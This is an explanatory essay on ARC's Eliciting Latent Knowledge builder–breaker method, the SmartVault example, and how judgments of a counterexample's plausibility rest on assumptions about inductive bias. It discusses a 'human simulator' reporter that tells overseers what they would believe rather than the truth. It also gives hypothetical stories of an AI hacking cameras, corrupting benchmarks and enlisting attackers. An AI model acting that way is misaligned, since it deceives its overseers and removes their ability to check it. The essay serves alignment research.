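# How alignment counterexamples are judged plausible, and what those judgments assume about training

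## What is the builder–breaker game, and what is a human simulator?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers intend. Researchers usually judge a training method by training a system with it and looking at the result, but in the builder–breaker game they judge the method on paper. One player, the builder, proposes a method for training an AI system. The other, the breaker, describes a case in which that method would produce a system that clearly behaves badly. If the description survives scrutiny, it counts as a counterexample, and the builder has to propose something else. One researcher can play both roles.

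The game is best known from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. The report addresses one problem, how to get a model to tell people what it knows when they cannot check the answer, and the field now calls this problem ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a method that works however capable models become and whatever they learn, so a single failure rules a method out. They also like working this way because a researcher can try many methods on paper in the time it takes to implement one. The bad model that recurs in their counterexamples is the human simulator, which answers a question by working out what a person would believe instead of what is true.

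### The SmartVault

The report's running example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. A camera watches the diamond. The building also has many sensors and actuators, which are far too complicated for the owner to operate by hand, so an AI operates them.

The core of that system is a predictor, a neural network that takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted videos and judge how good each outcome looks. Another model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted outcome looks best according to this model.

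People judge only the predicted video, which can look just as good when the diamond has been replaced with a convincing fake, or the camera is transmitting a false picture, as when the diamond is still on its pedestal. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them. A clever enough plan might defeat every camera, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to guard against their own security system is in an unstable position. The researchers start instead from the observation that a predictor must somewhere represent the hacking to forecast correctly what a hacked camera will show. People should therefore be able to ask the predictor whether the camera has been hacked.

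To do this, the builder adds a second output to the predictor, called the reporter. The reporter takes a question in ordinary language and the predictor's internal state, and returns an answer. It needs examples with correct answers to learn from, but nobody can supply them for the plans that matter most. The builder therefore first proposes training it only on questions that people can answer with confidence. In these examples, a weak AI operates the building, so the labellers can follow everything that happens. The AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so crudely that anyone would notice. The builder hopes that a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly. The authors find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening and putting that into words may be the natural way to answer.

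### Two reporters with the same training record

To attack the proposal, the breaker has to describe how the predictor and the labellers reason. The report models both as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, such as "a robber is in the room" and "the camera shows a diamond", with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it. It also gives the probability of each value of a variable, given the values of the variables with arrows pointing to it. Together, these probabilities determine how likely each combination of values for all the variables is, so anyone who observes some of the variables can calculate the probabilities for the rest. This calculation is called inference.

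The predictor and the labellers have different nets. A person's net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a node for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. Both nets contain the video and the actions. Two quite different reporters can connect the nets.

The builder hopes to get the direct translator. When asked "Is the diamond in the room?", it searches the predictor's position nodes for the diamond, checks which human category that position falls under, sets the human node to match, and reads off the answer. It does not use what the camera shows.

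The human simulator takes only three things from the predictor: the video so far, the actions, and the video to come. It feeds these into a copy of the human net, runs inference there, and reports what a person would conclude. Christiano gave this behaviour a formula in an earlier note, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, ω is what the person observes, s is a possible state of the world as the person conceives it, and O(s) is what the person would observe in s. P(s | O(s) = ω) is the person's belief after seeing ω, and Answer turns that belief into words. The real state of the room affects the answer only through ω.

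In an easy case, the weak AI is in charge, and a robber walks in, takes the diamond and leaves. The direct translator finds that the diamond is outside the building and answers "no". The human simulator finds an empty pedestal in the predicted video, infers that a person would think the diamond is gone, and also answers "no". The labeller, who has seen the same video, writes "no" too.

Suppose the strong AI chooses a plan that no person could understand, and it ends with the robber having the diamond and the camera sending a picture of a full pedestal. The predictor forecasts that picture because its net represents the tampering. The direct translator looks up the diamond's position, finds that it is in the robber's pack, and answers "no". The human simulator gives the human net the picture of the full pedestal and a list of actions that mean nothing to a person, and answers "yes".

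| Situation | Predicted video | What a labeller would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a hacked camera (absent from training) | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | No | Yes |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later write-up of a contest for solutions, describes the same contrast. When two worlds produce identical observations, the human simulator must give the same answer in both, while the direct translator can tell them apart.

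Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting its parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, where both reporters give the labeller's answer. The two reporters therefore have the same loss, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

At best, the direct translator matches the human simulator's loss. If a labeller makes even one confident mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and the direct translator does not, so the human simulator gets the lower loss. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because they see several promising ways to reduce or tolerate them and because the problem remains when the labels are perfect. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski argues more generally that feedback that fits the lesson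 a trainer intends will also fit a precise model of the process that produces the feedback. On this view, the human simulator represents a class of counterexamples that any robust safety plan would have to rule out.

### The rules of the game

The exchange so far has been one round. In general a round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which stipulates how the world, the AI and the labellers work.
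3. The builder describes the reporter they hope training will find in that test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead.
5. The builder may reply that the scenario is implausible, by asking for more detail until an inconsistency turns up or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the reply succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. The game ends when nobody can break the latest strategy, or when one test case defeats every strategy anyone can think of.

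In the report's second round, the builder has a person operate the SmartVault, try to fool other people who are watching, and label the outcome. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. The observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer therefore gives wrong answers in training and is penalized. The breaker responds with a better simulator, which does the best inference it can in the human net, so it in effect checks all hundred vulnerabilities and matches the operator's labels. It still fails once the AI exploits some fact about transistors that is missing from the human net. When the builder next uses AI assistants to improve people's understanding, the breaker simulates the improved people. After several such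 rounds, Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data will not be enough, and that something has to make training prefer the direct translator even when the data don't favor it.

To win, the breaker must show that the model answered badly while knowing better, which the report divides into three requirements. First, the model must understand the question. The breaker can show this, for instance, if the model can predict how people would answer hypothetical questions about what the words mean. Second, the answer must be unambiguously wrong. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original is a clear case of theft, but a thief replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is not, so the breaker should avoid such examples. Third, the model must know that its answer is wrong. The best sign of this is that it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event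 while denying that the event took place.

Readers questioned the second burden in the comments under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work. They asked how "yes" could be clearly wrong if no person could ever find out whether the diamond is there. Cotra replied that the method of theft may be beyond human comprehension as long as the outcome, a diamond no longer in the room, is not. Ramana Kumar doubted this distinction, because doubt about the fact and doubt about whether anyone could detect it looked the same to him. An author of the report answered with toy universes, in which an outside observer can see exactly which features of the world give rise to beliefs about diamonds, and can therefore tell whether those features are present even if nobody inside could. The author also conceded that ARC has no precise definition of "no ambiguity". The informal notion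 seems good enough for the SmartVault, because a missing diamond is not a borderline case.

All three burdens concern how a bad reporter behaves once it exists. In the fourth step, the breaker also makes the selection claim, which is that training could find this reporter rather than another with the same loss.

### What decides between models that fit equally well

A learning procedure's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one model over others that fit the training data equally well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates this with curve fitting. Suppose the data points lie on a straight line and the model is a polynomial with many terms. Many choices of coefficients produce a curve that passes through every point, and most of these curves wiggle wildly between the points. If the procedure includes a penalty that grows with the order of each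 term, it will settle on the straight line, which fits as well as the other curves and has the smallest penalty.

Every learning procedure needs such a bias. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm makes restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. We therefore cannot expect training to be neutral between the two reporters.

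One way to express a bias is with a prior, which assigns each candidate model h a probability P(h) before any data arrive. Bayesian reasoning then favours the model with the largest P(data | h) × P(h), or equivalently the smallest −log P(data | h) − log P(h). The first term measures misfit to the data, and the second penalises models with low prior probability. Arguments about ELK centre on three measures that such a penalty might be based on.

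A model's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the model in some fixed programming language. No general method can compute it exactly, but Wilson points out that the size of the model's stored file gives an upper bound. A simplicity prior gives a model of description length K a probability of about 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves the probability.

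Computation time is the number of steps the model needs to produce one answer. A speed prior favours models that need few.

Circuit size is the number of elementary operations in a fixed network that computes the function. A circuit has no loops, so an operation that a program repeats a thousand times appears in the circuit a thousand times.

These measures can give different results. A program that chooses a chess move by trying every possible continuation can be written in a few lines, but it would run for longer than anyone could wait. A table of answers to a billion questions is very long, but looking up an entry takes almost no time. Both require enormous circuits, the first because every step becomes a separate operation and the second because the circuit has to contain the table. A function with a small circuit is fairly short to describe and fairly quick to compute, since one can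 list the circuit's operations and carry them out.

A builder can put any of these measures into the training objective as a regulariser, a penalty added to the loss. For a reporter R,

score(R) = training loss(R) + λ × penalty(R)

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and training looks for the reporter with the lowest score. The pseudocode in Christiano and colleagues sets λ to 0.1. Their complexity penalty is the sum of the squared parameters, a rough stand-in for description length, and their speed penalty is the time the reporter takes to answer. Write T for the direct translator and H for the human simulator. Then

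score(H) − score(T) = [loss(H) − loss(T)] + λ × [penalty(H) − penalty(T)]

When the losses tie, the first bracket is zero and the penalty determines the winner, however small λ is. If the penalties are 40 for the direct translator and 50 for the human simulator, λ is 0.1, and both losses are zero, the scores are 4 and 5, and the direct translator wins. If the penalties were swapped, the human simulator would win by the same margin. A builder can also tolerate some labelling error, because the direct translator still wins as long as the extra loss it suffers from mistaken labels is smaller than λ times the amount by which its penalty is lower.

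Setting λ to zero removes only the explicit bias. The network's architecture, the details of gradient descent and when training stops also favour some solutions over others. A claim about which solution training selects is about their combined effect.

The breaker may stipulate how the predictor works. Christiano and colleagues say that if a predictor could happen to reason with a Bayes net, the strategy must work in that case, however unlikely it is. They give the breaker less freedom over the reporter. A footnote considers a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". On data from before 2022, it would do as well as the direct translator, just as the human simulator does, but they do not count it because they think realistic regularisation would deal with it. About the human simulator, they say only that it is not obvious whether gradient descent would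 find it or the direct translator, and that this is enough to worry them.

Alex Turner objected to this style of argument in a comment under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He thinks that whether a trained system ends up modelling the feedback process depends on inductive biases and the details of machine learning, and that experiments could do much to narrow the question. In his view, breakers tend to treat a speculative danger as if it had already settled the question. The banana reporter and the human simulator have the same training loss, but only the human simulator counts as a plausible counterexample. What justifies the breaker's claim that training might pick it?

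## What counts as a plausible failure story?

Christiano set out the method and its standard of plausibility in *My research methodology* (March 2021), nine months before the ELK report. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether most techniques prevent this depends on what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change as they grow, but Christiano wants an algorithm that works regardless. The algorithm must also be competitive, meaning that training a system with it costs little more than training the same system without the safeguard. He rejects an algorithm as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI or is uncompetitive.

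The first story in the post is an early form of the SmartVault, in which the AI's plan involves secretly gathering resources and using them to show the cameras a convincing fake scene. Christiano thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually, though it is far from certain and might take a long time. He still rejects the algorithm, because the story contradicts nothing he knows of about the world.

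### How low the bar is

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments how compelling a story has to be before Christiano gives up on an algorithm. Christiano answered that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he called a pretty low bar. A plausible story in this sense may be quite improbable, and readers who miss this can mistake a breaker's stories for forecasts. For example, Demski writes in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that someone who reads a lot of alignment research could easily conclude that researchers expect systems trained by reward to seize control of the reward signal, a failure called wireheading. According to Demski, the researchers mean only that the rewards cannot rule out a system that does this.

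Another commenter asked how broadly the word "plausible" applies, and proposed a scale of five attitudes a developer might take to an alignment scheme.

| Attitude | The developer is satisfied when |
|---|---|
| Naive alignment | they can tell a story about how the scheme works |
| Typical-case alignment | they have tried hard to think of failures, and failure does not seem the most likely outcome |
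| Worst-case alignment | they have tried hard and cannot think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | they have tried hard and cannot think of a logically and physically possible failure |
| Security mindset | they can also argue that the scheme will not fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely true |

A commenter took Christiano's method to be worst-case alignment, and pointed out that a loose reading of "plausible" turns it into ordinary paranoia, while a strict reading turns it into typical-case alignment. Christiano replied that he does not see worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia as very different, because plausibility is a spectrum and he sees no need to draw a firm line. He expects the most plausible remaining failure to become less plausible as algorithms improve, and the goal is for it to become obviously and completely implausible. He described the security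 mindset as a further stopping point on the same path, and expects experiments to replace more of the theory as researchers approach it.

That reply is reasonable while every known algorithm fails by a wide margin, because a vague standard does no harm when no cases are borderline. It helps less when a researcher's best algorithm has one remaining failure story of middling plausibility. In a later, admiring review of *My research methodology*, Ben Pace counted the standard for a plausible failure story among its judgment calls, along with the standards for a sufficiently precise algorithm and a sufficiently doomed one.

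Shah doubted that he could apply the standard himself, because one story seems to meet it every time. In that story, the model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance the designers considered, then fails when one they overlooked arises. Nothing we know contradicts this story, whatever the algorithm. Christiano said that he often starts from a story this general, but then asks what the rule is, what the circumstance is, and why the combination leads to disaster. He cannot keep adding detail until he has specified a billion parameters, so he asks for more a limited number of times and then accepts that the story seems plausible enough. He agreed with Shah that this takes discretion.

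### Testing a story by adding detail

The story about the hacked cameras shows what Christiano means by detail. To explain how the AI fools people, he suggests that it opens a security hole by changing some configuration files and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. To explain what it gains, he supposes that people asked it to design a computing cluster, and that it corrupts the benchmarks they use to measure the cluster's performance. Each addition could have exposed a contradiction in the story, but none did.

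A stranger story in the same post did run into a contradiction. It describes how imitative generalisation, a family of proposals for keeping an AI's knowledge understandable, could fail. Ordinary training searches for the model that best predicts the data, such as the next pixel of a video, and that model may be incomprehensible. Imitative generalisation searches only among models that a person can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants. It looks for one that the person finds believable and can use to predict the data well. Someone who can predict a camera's output with a model they understand should also be able to tell from the model whether the camera has been hacked.

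Roughly, the search looks for the model z that maximises

log P(data | z) + log P(z)

where the first term measures how well a person using z predicts the data, and P(z) is how probable the person would have thought z beforehand.

Now suppose that the best predictions come from a model of the world as atoms. The AI predicts even human behaviour by simulating the atoms that people consist of. The data are bits stored in a computer, which also consists of atoms, and there is an easy way to read those bits off the simulation. The AI learns the simulation and the reading procedure, and nothing explicit about which atoms make up a diamond or a person. To answer questions about diamonds, someone would have to add a dictionary d that connects atoms to familiar things. The dictionary does not improve the predictions, so the first term stays the same. The second term can only fall, because

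log P(z, d) = log P(z) + log P(d | z) ≤ log P(z)

The search therefore selects the model without the dictionary. People can then predict every pixel but cannot tell whether the diamond is in the room.

Christiano found that this story could not happen. It requires the simulation to include the computer that runs it, and no computer can simulate itself atom by atom. The computer would have to keep track of all its own atoms using only those atoms, while also simulating everything else.

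In the repaired story, the AI is less extreme. It models some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, as any real system must, but its model is still lower-level than the one people use, or perhaps just simpler and alien to them. A computer could run such a model. Adding a dictionary would still lower the prior probability without improving the predictions, so the search would still leave it out. Christiano concluded that the repaired story could probably happen, though he allowed that more detail might reveal another contradiction.

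The contradiction concerned the size of the simulation, which the argument about the dictionary never depended on. That made the repair easy, and it is also a reason to take the argument more seriously than the example of the atoms. The ELK report keeps the atoms mainly as an illustration. Christiano and colleagues call this sort of deep mismatch in physics a useful mental picture but do not think it very likely. They worry far more about messy mismatches that people would struggle to describe.

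Many people object that real networks do not learn to simulate physics or to deduce theorems from a list of axioms. Christiano agrees, but expects powerful networks to take steps that resemble deduction and physical modelling in the course of messier thinking. He has also never seen an alignment scheme that works because the model is complicated. A large, messy model is more likely to contain some easily understood neuron, but less likely to be understandable in every part. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues concede that messiness may change when a failure occurs. As a caricature, they suggest that a method that works for a tidy Bayes net of up to a billion parameters might work for a messy AI of up to a trillion.

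### The burden of proof

The ELK report uses the standard to decide which test cases are fair. Christiano and colleagues accept the Bayes-net predictor, though it may be unlikely, because it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. The commenter's table uses those words for ordinary paranoia.

A footnote to the report shows what the rule means for the builder. The builder proposes using AI assistants to speed up science until people understand everything the SmartVault's AI understands, and the breaker replies that gradient descent may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model could well take much more compute to train. If so, the assistants would need too much compute, and the AI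 would know things that people do not.

Nobody has shown that gradient descent has this advantage, and the authors say in the footnote only that it looks plausible on the surface. A builder could defeat the counterexample with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but it is not clear how to make that argument. If the builder asks whether people could learn a certain fact by one method, then by another, and so on, a breaker can answer "no" every time without contradicting themselves.

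So the breaker wins whenever nobody knows the answer. This is the right default for a method meant to protect against the unknown, but a builder may have to abandon a sound proposal because nobody can yet prove the fact it depends on.

In return, the breaker has one duty, to make the story more precise on request. Christiano and colleagues compare a vague counterexample to an informal proof, which a mathematician leaves informal expecting that someone could formalise it. If every attempt to make a counterexample precise failed, they would take that as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far. They are most precise in an appendix that works through a counterexample set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules.

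### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers also assume the worst, as the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris describes in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message they sent. A scheme that works under total surveillance also works under less surveillance, including the usual case where nobody is listening. If no such scheme exists, cryptographers learn that they need some other way to keep eavesdroppers out.

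Christiano sees a closer analogy in the early history of cryptography. Modern cryptographers began with informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually replaced them with definitions such as semantic security. Roughly, an encryption scheme is semantically secure if an eavesdropper who sees an encrypted message learns nothing useful about its contents. People who study algorithms also begin with a vague hard case, such as a graph (a network of points and connecting lines) that has two dense clusters with only two lines between them. They then tell a story about how an algorithm would fail on it.

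Christiano acknowledges a limit to the comparison with algorithm theory. A theorist can list every point and line in a graph and work out exactly what an algorithm does with it, but the world is too complicated to describe that way. He concedes that the theorist's sense of what counts as a hard case is therefore better grounded, but he regards the difference as mostly one of degree. Theorists rarely write out the whole graph either, and an alignment story can be exact where it matters, for example about the formal language in which a model makes deductions and the order in which it searches for proofs. Yet he also lists the imprecision of "plausible story" as a big reason to doubt that worst-case alignment will be as easy to solve in theory as other theoretical problems have been. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

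In the comments, Wei Dai said the comparison had made him much more pessimistic about alignment and asked why it had not done the same to Christiano. Christiano answered that practical systems mostly fail because their makers give security a low priority, and that theorists can usually describe the possible attacks in advance. He expected that someone with his background could take almost any system with a published security proof and quickly describe an attack that the proof does not cover. As a test he suggested SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and guessed that people already know of a material weakness in its proof. If he is right, someone determined to break a proposal will probably find most of its holes. But the SSH example was a guess about one protocol, and he said he might become more pessimistic if he went through real cases where an analysis had gone wrong in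 subtle ways.

He also doubted that alignment closely resembles security. A cryptographer faces an attacker who already exists, whereas alignment seemed to him more about not creating one.

### What the breaker stipulates and what the breaker predicts

Shlegeris makes a related distinction in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. A misaligned AI that wants to get past its overseers will look for any gap they have left, so closing most of the gaps achieves very little. Gradient descent isn't trying to find dangerous models, so the risk depends on how common they are among the models that could pass through training, not just on whether any exist. If half of the models gradient descent might find were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of a good result. Shlegeris thinks alignment researchers often confuse these two situations, and he had just caught himself doing it when he wrote the post.

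A counterexample in the builder–breaker game contains both kinds of reasoning. The breaker may stipulate everything in the test case, such as the SmartVault's two Bayes nets and its hackable camera. The builder has promised a strategy that works in every possible situation, so the builder can object only that the situation is impossible. Consistency is therefore the natural test for this part of the counterexample. The breaker may choose any consistent case, just as a theorist may test an algorithm on any graph, however odd.

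The breaker cannot stipulate the selection claim in the same way. The theorist who chooses the graph does not also choose what the algorithm does with it, because the graph and the algorithm determine that. Likewise, the test case and the training strategy determine which reporter training produces, or at least how likely each one is. A breaker who names the human simulator is therefore predicting that training will produce it.

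The atom story also contains both a test case and a selection claim. Part of the test case is that an atomic model predicts the data best, and this is where Christiano found the contradiction. The selection claim is that the search would leave out the dictionary. He derived this from the objective, in which the builder had explicitly included a penalty for improbable models. The first ELK proposal has no such penalty, and the two reporters have the same loss, so the breaker has nothing comparable to derive a selection claim from.

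Christiano told Shah that one way to shoot down a story is to show that some other model does better on the training data, or that training would learn it more readily. If the direct translator and the human simulator have equal loss, only the second objection is left. Everything the breaker has stipulated about the SmartVault is consistent with training finding either one. Is that consistency enough to support the breaker's choice between them?

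## Can a breaker judge plausibility without assuming anything about training?

Consistency cannot be enough, because the banana reporter, which answers honestly until 2022, is also consistent. Christiano and colleagues exclude it in a footnote, where they write that to have any hope of generalisation, a builder must either regularise the reporter or rely on a hypothesis about which models gradient descent tends to learn. Their examples of regularisation are early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every quirk of the data, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. They put the issue aside until later in their report, and meanwhile trust realistic regularisation to deal with cases like this one.

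The game therefore contains an assumption about training from its first round. Few people would object to it, since nobody expects a network to start saying "banana" on New Year's Day. But a breaker who wants to assume nothing about training would have to give it up, and a small example shows what would happen then.

### Six labels, four reporters

Suppose a reporter receives only three bits and answers a single question, "Was the diamond stolen?" The first bit is 1 if a robber took the diamond. The second is 1 if someone has hacked the camera to always show a full pedestal, and no viewer can detect the hack. The third is 1 at night. Three bits have 8 possible settings, and a reporter answers yes or no for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible reporters.

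Labellers can answer correctly in six of the eight settings. In the four where nobody has touched the diamond, they see it on its pedestal and say "no", whether or not the camera is hacked. In the two where a robber takes it in front of a working camera, they say "yes". Nobody labels the other two, where a robber takes it while the camera is hacked, either by day or at night. A reporter could give either answer in each of those two, so 2^2 = 4 reporters fit all six labels.

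| Reporter | Hidden theft by day | Hidden theft at night | Bits it depends on | Settings answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Yes | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| Human simulator | No | No | 2 | 2 |
| Exception for night | Yes | No | 3 | 3 |
| Exception for day | No | Yes | 3 | 3 |

All four reporters fit the labels perfectly. Most people would still dismiss the last two at once, because the time of day makes no difference in any labelled case. That preference is sensible, but it does not come from the labels.

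A learner with no preference among the four reporters could only guess. If each reporter is equally likely to be the right one, the learner gets half its answers right on average, because whatever it answers for the two unlabelled settings, one reporter agrees with both answers, two agree with exactly one, and one agrees with neither.

David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996, now known as a no-free-lunch theorem. It applies when the labels contain no errors and a learning algorithm is scored by its error rate on inputs outside the training data. Averaged over all the functions the algorithm might have to learn, weighted equally, the score is the same for every algorithm. On this average, an algorithm that picks the candidate with the best record on held-out data does no better than one that picks the worst. Learning works in practice because the functions people care about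 are not spread evenly over the possibilities, and successful algorithms have biases that suit those functions.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about ordinary reasoning in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined an object as "grue" if someone examines it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements disagree about every emerald first examined after that date. The banana reporter is a grue-like hypothesis about how to answer questions.

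How complicated a hypothesis is depends on the language one starts from, as Goodman showed. In our language, "grue" is more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before that date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". Goodman's solution was that we extend the words that have a long record of successful use, which makes the choice a matter of our habits. In a network, the architecture and training procedure take the place of the language, so they determine whether an exception for 2022 makes a hypothesis more complicated.

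A breaker who could use any reporter that fits the data as a counterexample could defeat any proposal that relies on generalisation. The breaker would pick an input outside the training data where the answer matters, and name a model that agrees with all the data but gets that input wrong. This argument doesn't depend on the details of the proposal, so it would apply equally to a spam filter and the SmartVault. Adding a regulariser wouldn't help the builder either, unless the breaker accepted that training finds a model with a good score.

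Christiano and colleagues make a similar point against one of the builder's later proposals, which penalises reporters whose answers to different inputs are inconsistent. They suspect that some dishonest reporter could always pass such checks, because otherwise consistency would be enough to determine the truth. They think inductive biases are extremely important for choosing between consistent stories.

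### Worst among which possibilities?

A breaker may choose any consistent test case. It is less clear whether the breaker may also choose anything that training might favor, and "the proposal fails in the worst case" can be read in three ways.

If a breaker may assume any possible inductive bias, a proposal passes only if it yields a good reporter under all of them. The small example shows that no proposal relying on generalisation can pass.

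On an actual-bias reading, a proposal passes if it yields a good reporter in every test case, given the bias training actually has. The selection claim is then empirical, and someone could check it by training networks. But the networks people worry about most may be much more capable than any they can train today, and may have different biases.

On a restricted reading, a proposal must work under every bias in some class that people find reasonable. The verdict depends on which biases the class includes, and the table above shows how easily it can change. One reasonable learner prefers the reporter that depends on the fewest bits, which is the direct translator. Another gives the most common answer unless the labels force a different one. Four of the six labels are "no", so it answers "no" to both hidden thefts and picks the human simulator. Both learners reject the exceptions for day and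 night, so ruling out the banana reporter doesn't settle the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator.

Some phrases in the sources suggest the unrestricted reading. Christiano and colleagues want an AI to report what it knows "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally" (SGD is stochastic gradient descent). In *My research methodology*, Christiano had hoped to avoid egregious misalignment no matter how the empirical facts turned out. These phrases make sense if they are about the predictor, whose workings the breaker may stipulate. They cannot also allow any reporter, because then the banana reporter would count.

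Other passages suggest the actual-bias reading. The remark that it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find concerns a real procedure. The rules also let the builder win by arguing that the strategy would learn the desired reporter, and *My research methodology* allows that a failure story might contradict what we know about machine learning. But the case against the first ELK proposal does not rest on any measurement of which reporter gradient descent finds.

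The restricted reading fits the argument best. The word "realistic" in the footnote already limits which kinds of regularisation count. When the builder later proposes to penalise complexity, Christiano and colleagues mention that this could be done with early stopping or with weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero. They don't choose between these because they think essentially all such regularisers are open to the same counterexample. This is a claim about a class of biases, and once the class is fixed, the breaker can derive a selection claim from it, as Christiano did in the story about atoms.

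However, the boundary moves from one round to another. The builder later proposes penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. The direct translator depends on the details of one predictor, but the human simulator needs only the videos and the actions, so it would work with almost any predictor and incur a large penalty. The breaker responds with a reporter that checks whether the predictor is the one it was trained with. If so, it behaves like the human simulator, and if not, it outputs nonsense. This reporter avoids the penalty because it works with only one predictor, and its only extra work is a random spot check before each answer.

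This reporter also closely resembles the banana reporter, with "a different predictor" in place of "2022". Christiano and colleagues accept it as a counterexample because the builder's own objective now rewards the exception. They add that the counterexample fails if memorising the predictor takes too many parameters, though it would avoid that problem if the predictor had a short description. A reporter that looks absurd under one training objective can be a serious candidate under another, so a breaker cannot make a permanent list of absurd reporters.

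### How little a rejection claims

The breaker has a strong defence against all this. The builder set out to find a strategy that works in every case, and the breaker claims only that no one has shown that this one does. Christiano and colleagues do not predict that gradient descent will find the human simulator. They say that the possibility is enough to worry them, and that they would like either an argument that the approach won't fail or a new approach. On this defence, the selection claim is only that training might produce this reporter, for all anyone knows, not that it will.

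A rejected strategy may still be worth using. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that even some of the simplest approaches to the problem have not been thoroughly explored, and would probably play a part in a practical attempt at alignment today. One of the hopes it attributes to optimists is that its first proposal, training on easy questions, will simply work. It also says that a clear account of how a strategy could fail should show experimenters what to measure. Someone could therefore accept every rejection in the report and still train a reporter on easy questions, as the best method available.

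They want more because a strategy might work up to roughly human level and break down soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. They also think the problem may be hard to study, or even to notice, until it is very close. If so, a strategy's success so far is weak evidence about the cases that matter most, and it is reasonable to ask for an argument instead.

If a builder claims a guarantee, a breaker can fairly reply that neither of them knows gradient descent will avoid the human simulator. But nobody has proved that gradient descent avoids every banana reporter either. If ignorance were enough to make a counterexample plausible, the banana reporter would be plausible too, so the breaker needs some reason to take the human simulator more seriously.

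A little arithmetic shows what the reason has to be. Let T be the direct translator, H the human simulator and B the banana reporter. All three fit the training data equally well, so the data leave their relative probabilities where the prior put them:

P(H | data) / P(T | data) = P(H) / P(T)

and likewise for B. Now suppose that B is the direct translator plus an exception, and that the exception takes 30 bits to write down. Under a simplicity prior,

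P(B) / P(T) = 2^(−30)

or about one in a billion. The exception also adds a date check to every answer and some operations to the circuit, so a speed prior and a penalty on circuit size point the same way. We can work this out without knowing anything about how the direct translator does its job, because B contains all of T and something more.

The human simulator does not contain the direct translator. It has a model of a person instead of a set of translations, and either could be longer. We therefore can't tell whether P(H) / P(T) is large or small without knowing more about the predictor and the person. This gives the breaker a reason to treat the two bad reporters differently, provided that training does not disfavour the human simulator very heavily. That premise is much weaker than a forecast, but it is still a premise about training, and experiments could count against it.

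### The cost of drawing the line in the wrong place

A breaker will reject proposals that would have worked if they count too many bad models as plausible, and will pass unsafe proposals if they rule out too many.

Suppose gradient descent would always find the direct translator in the SmartVault. Then the first proposal was sound, and the trusted operator, the AI assistants and imitative generalisation were all attempts to deal with a reporter that training would never have produced. The builder has lost time and may end up with a method that costs more to train and so is less likely to be used.

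Suppose gradient descent would find the human simulator, but the breaker dismissed it as contrived, along with the banana reporter. The first proposal would then pass. When the owner asks whether the diamond is in the room, the reporter could answer "yes" even if the diamond is gone, and the owner would believe it. The training data would not have revealed the problem, because an honest reporter would give the same answers there.

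For a system whose failure could be catastrophic, the second mistake is much worse, so the breaker has good reason to be lenient about which failures count as plausible. That leniency needs a limit, because if every proposal fails, the test cannot help anyone choose between them, and people who are going to deploy something anyway will choose on other grounds.

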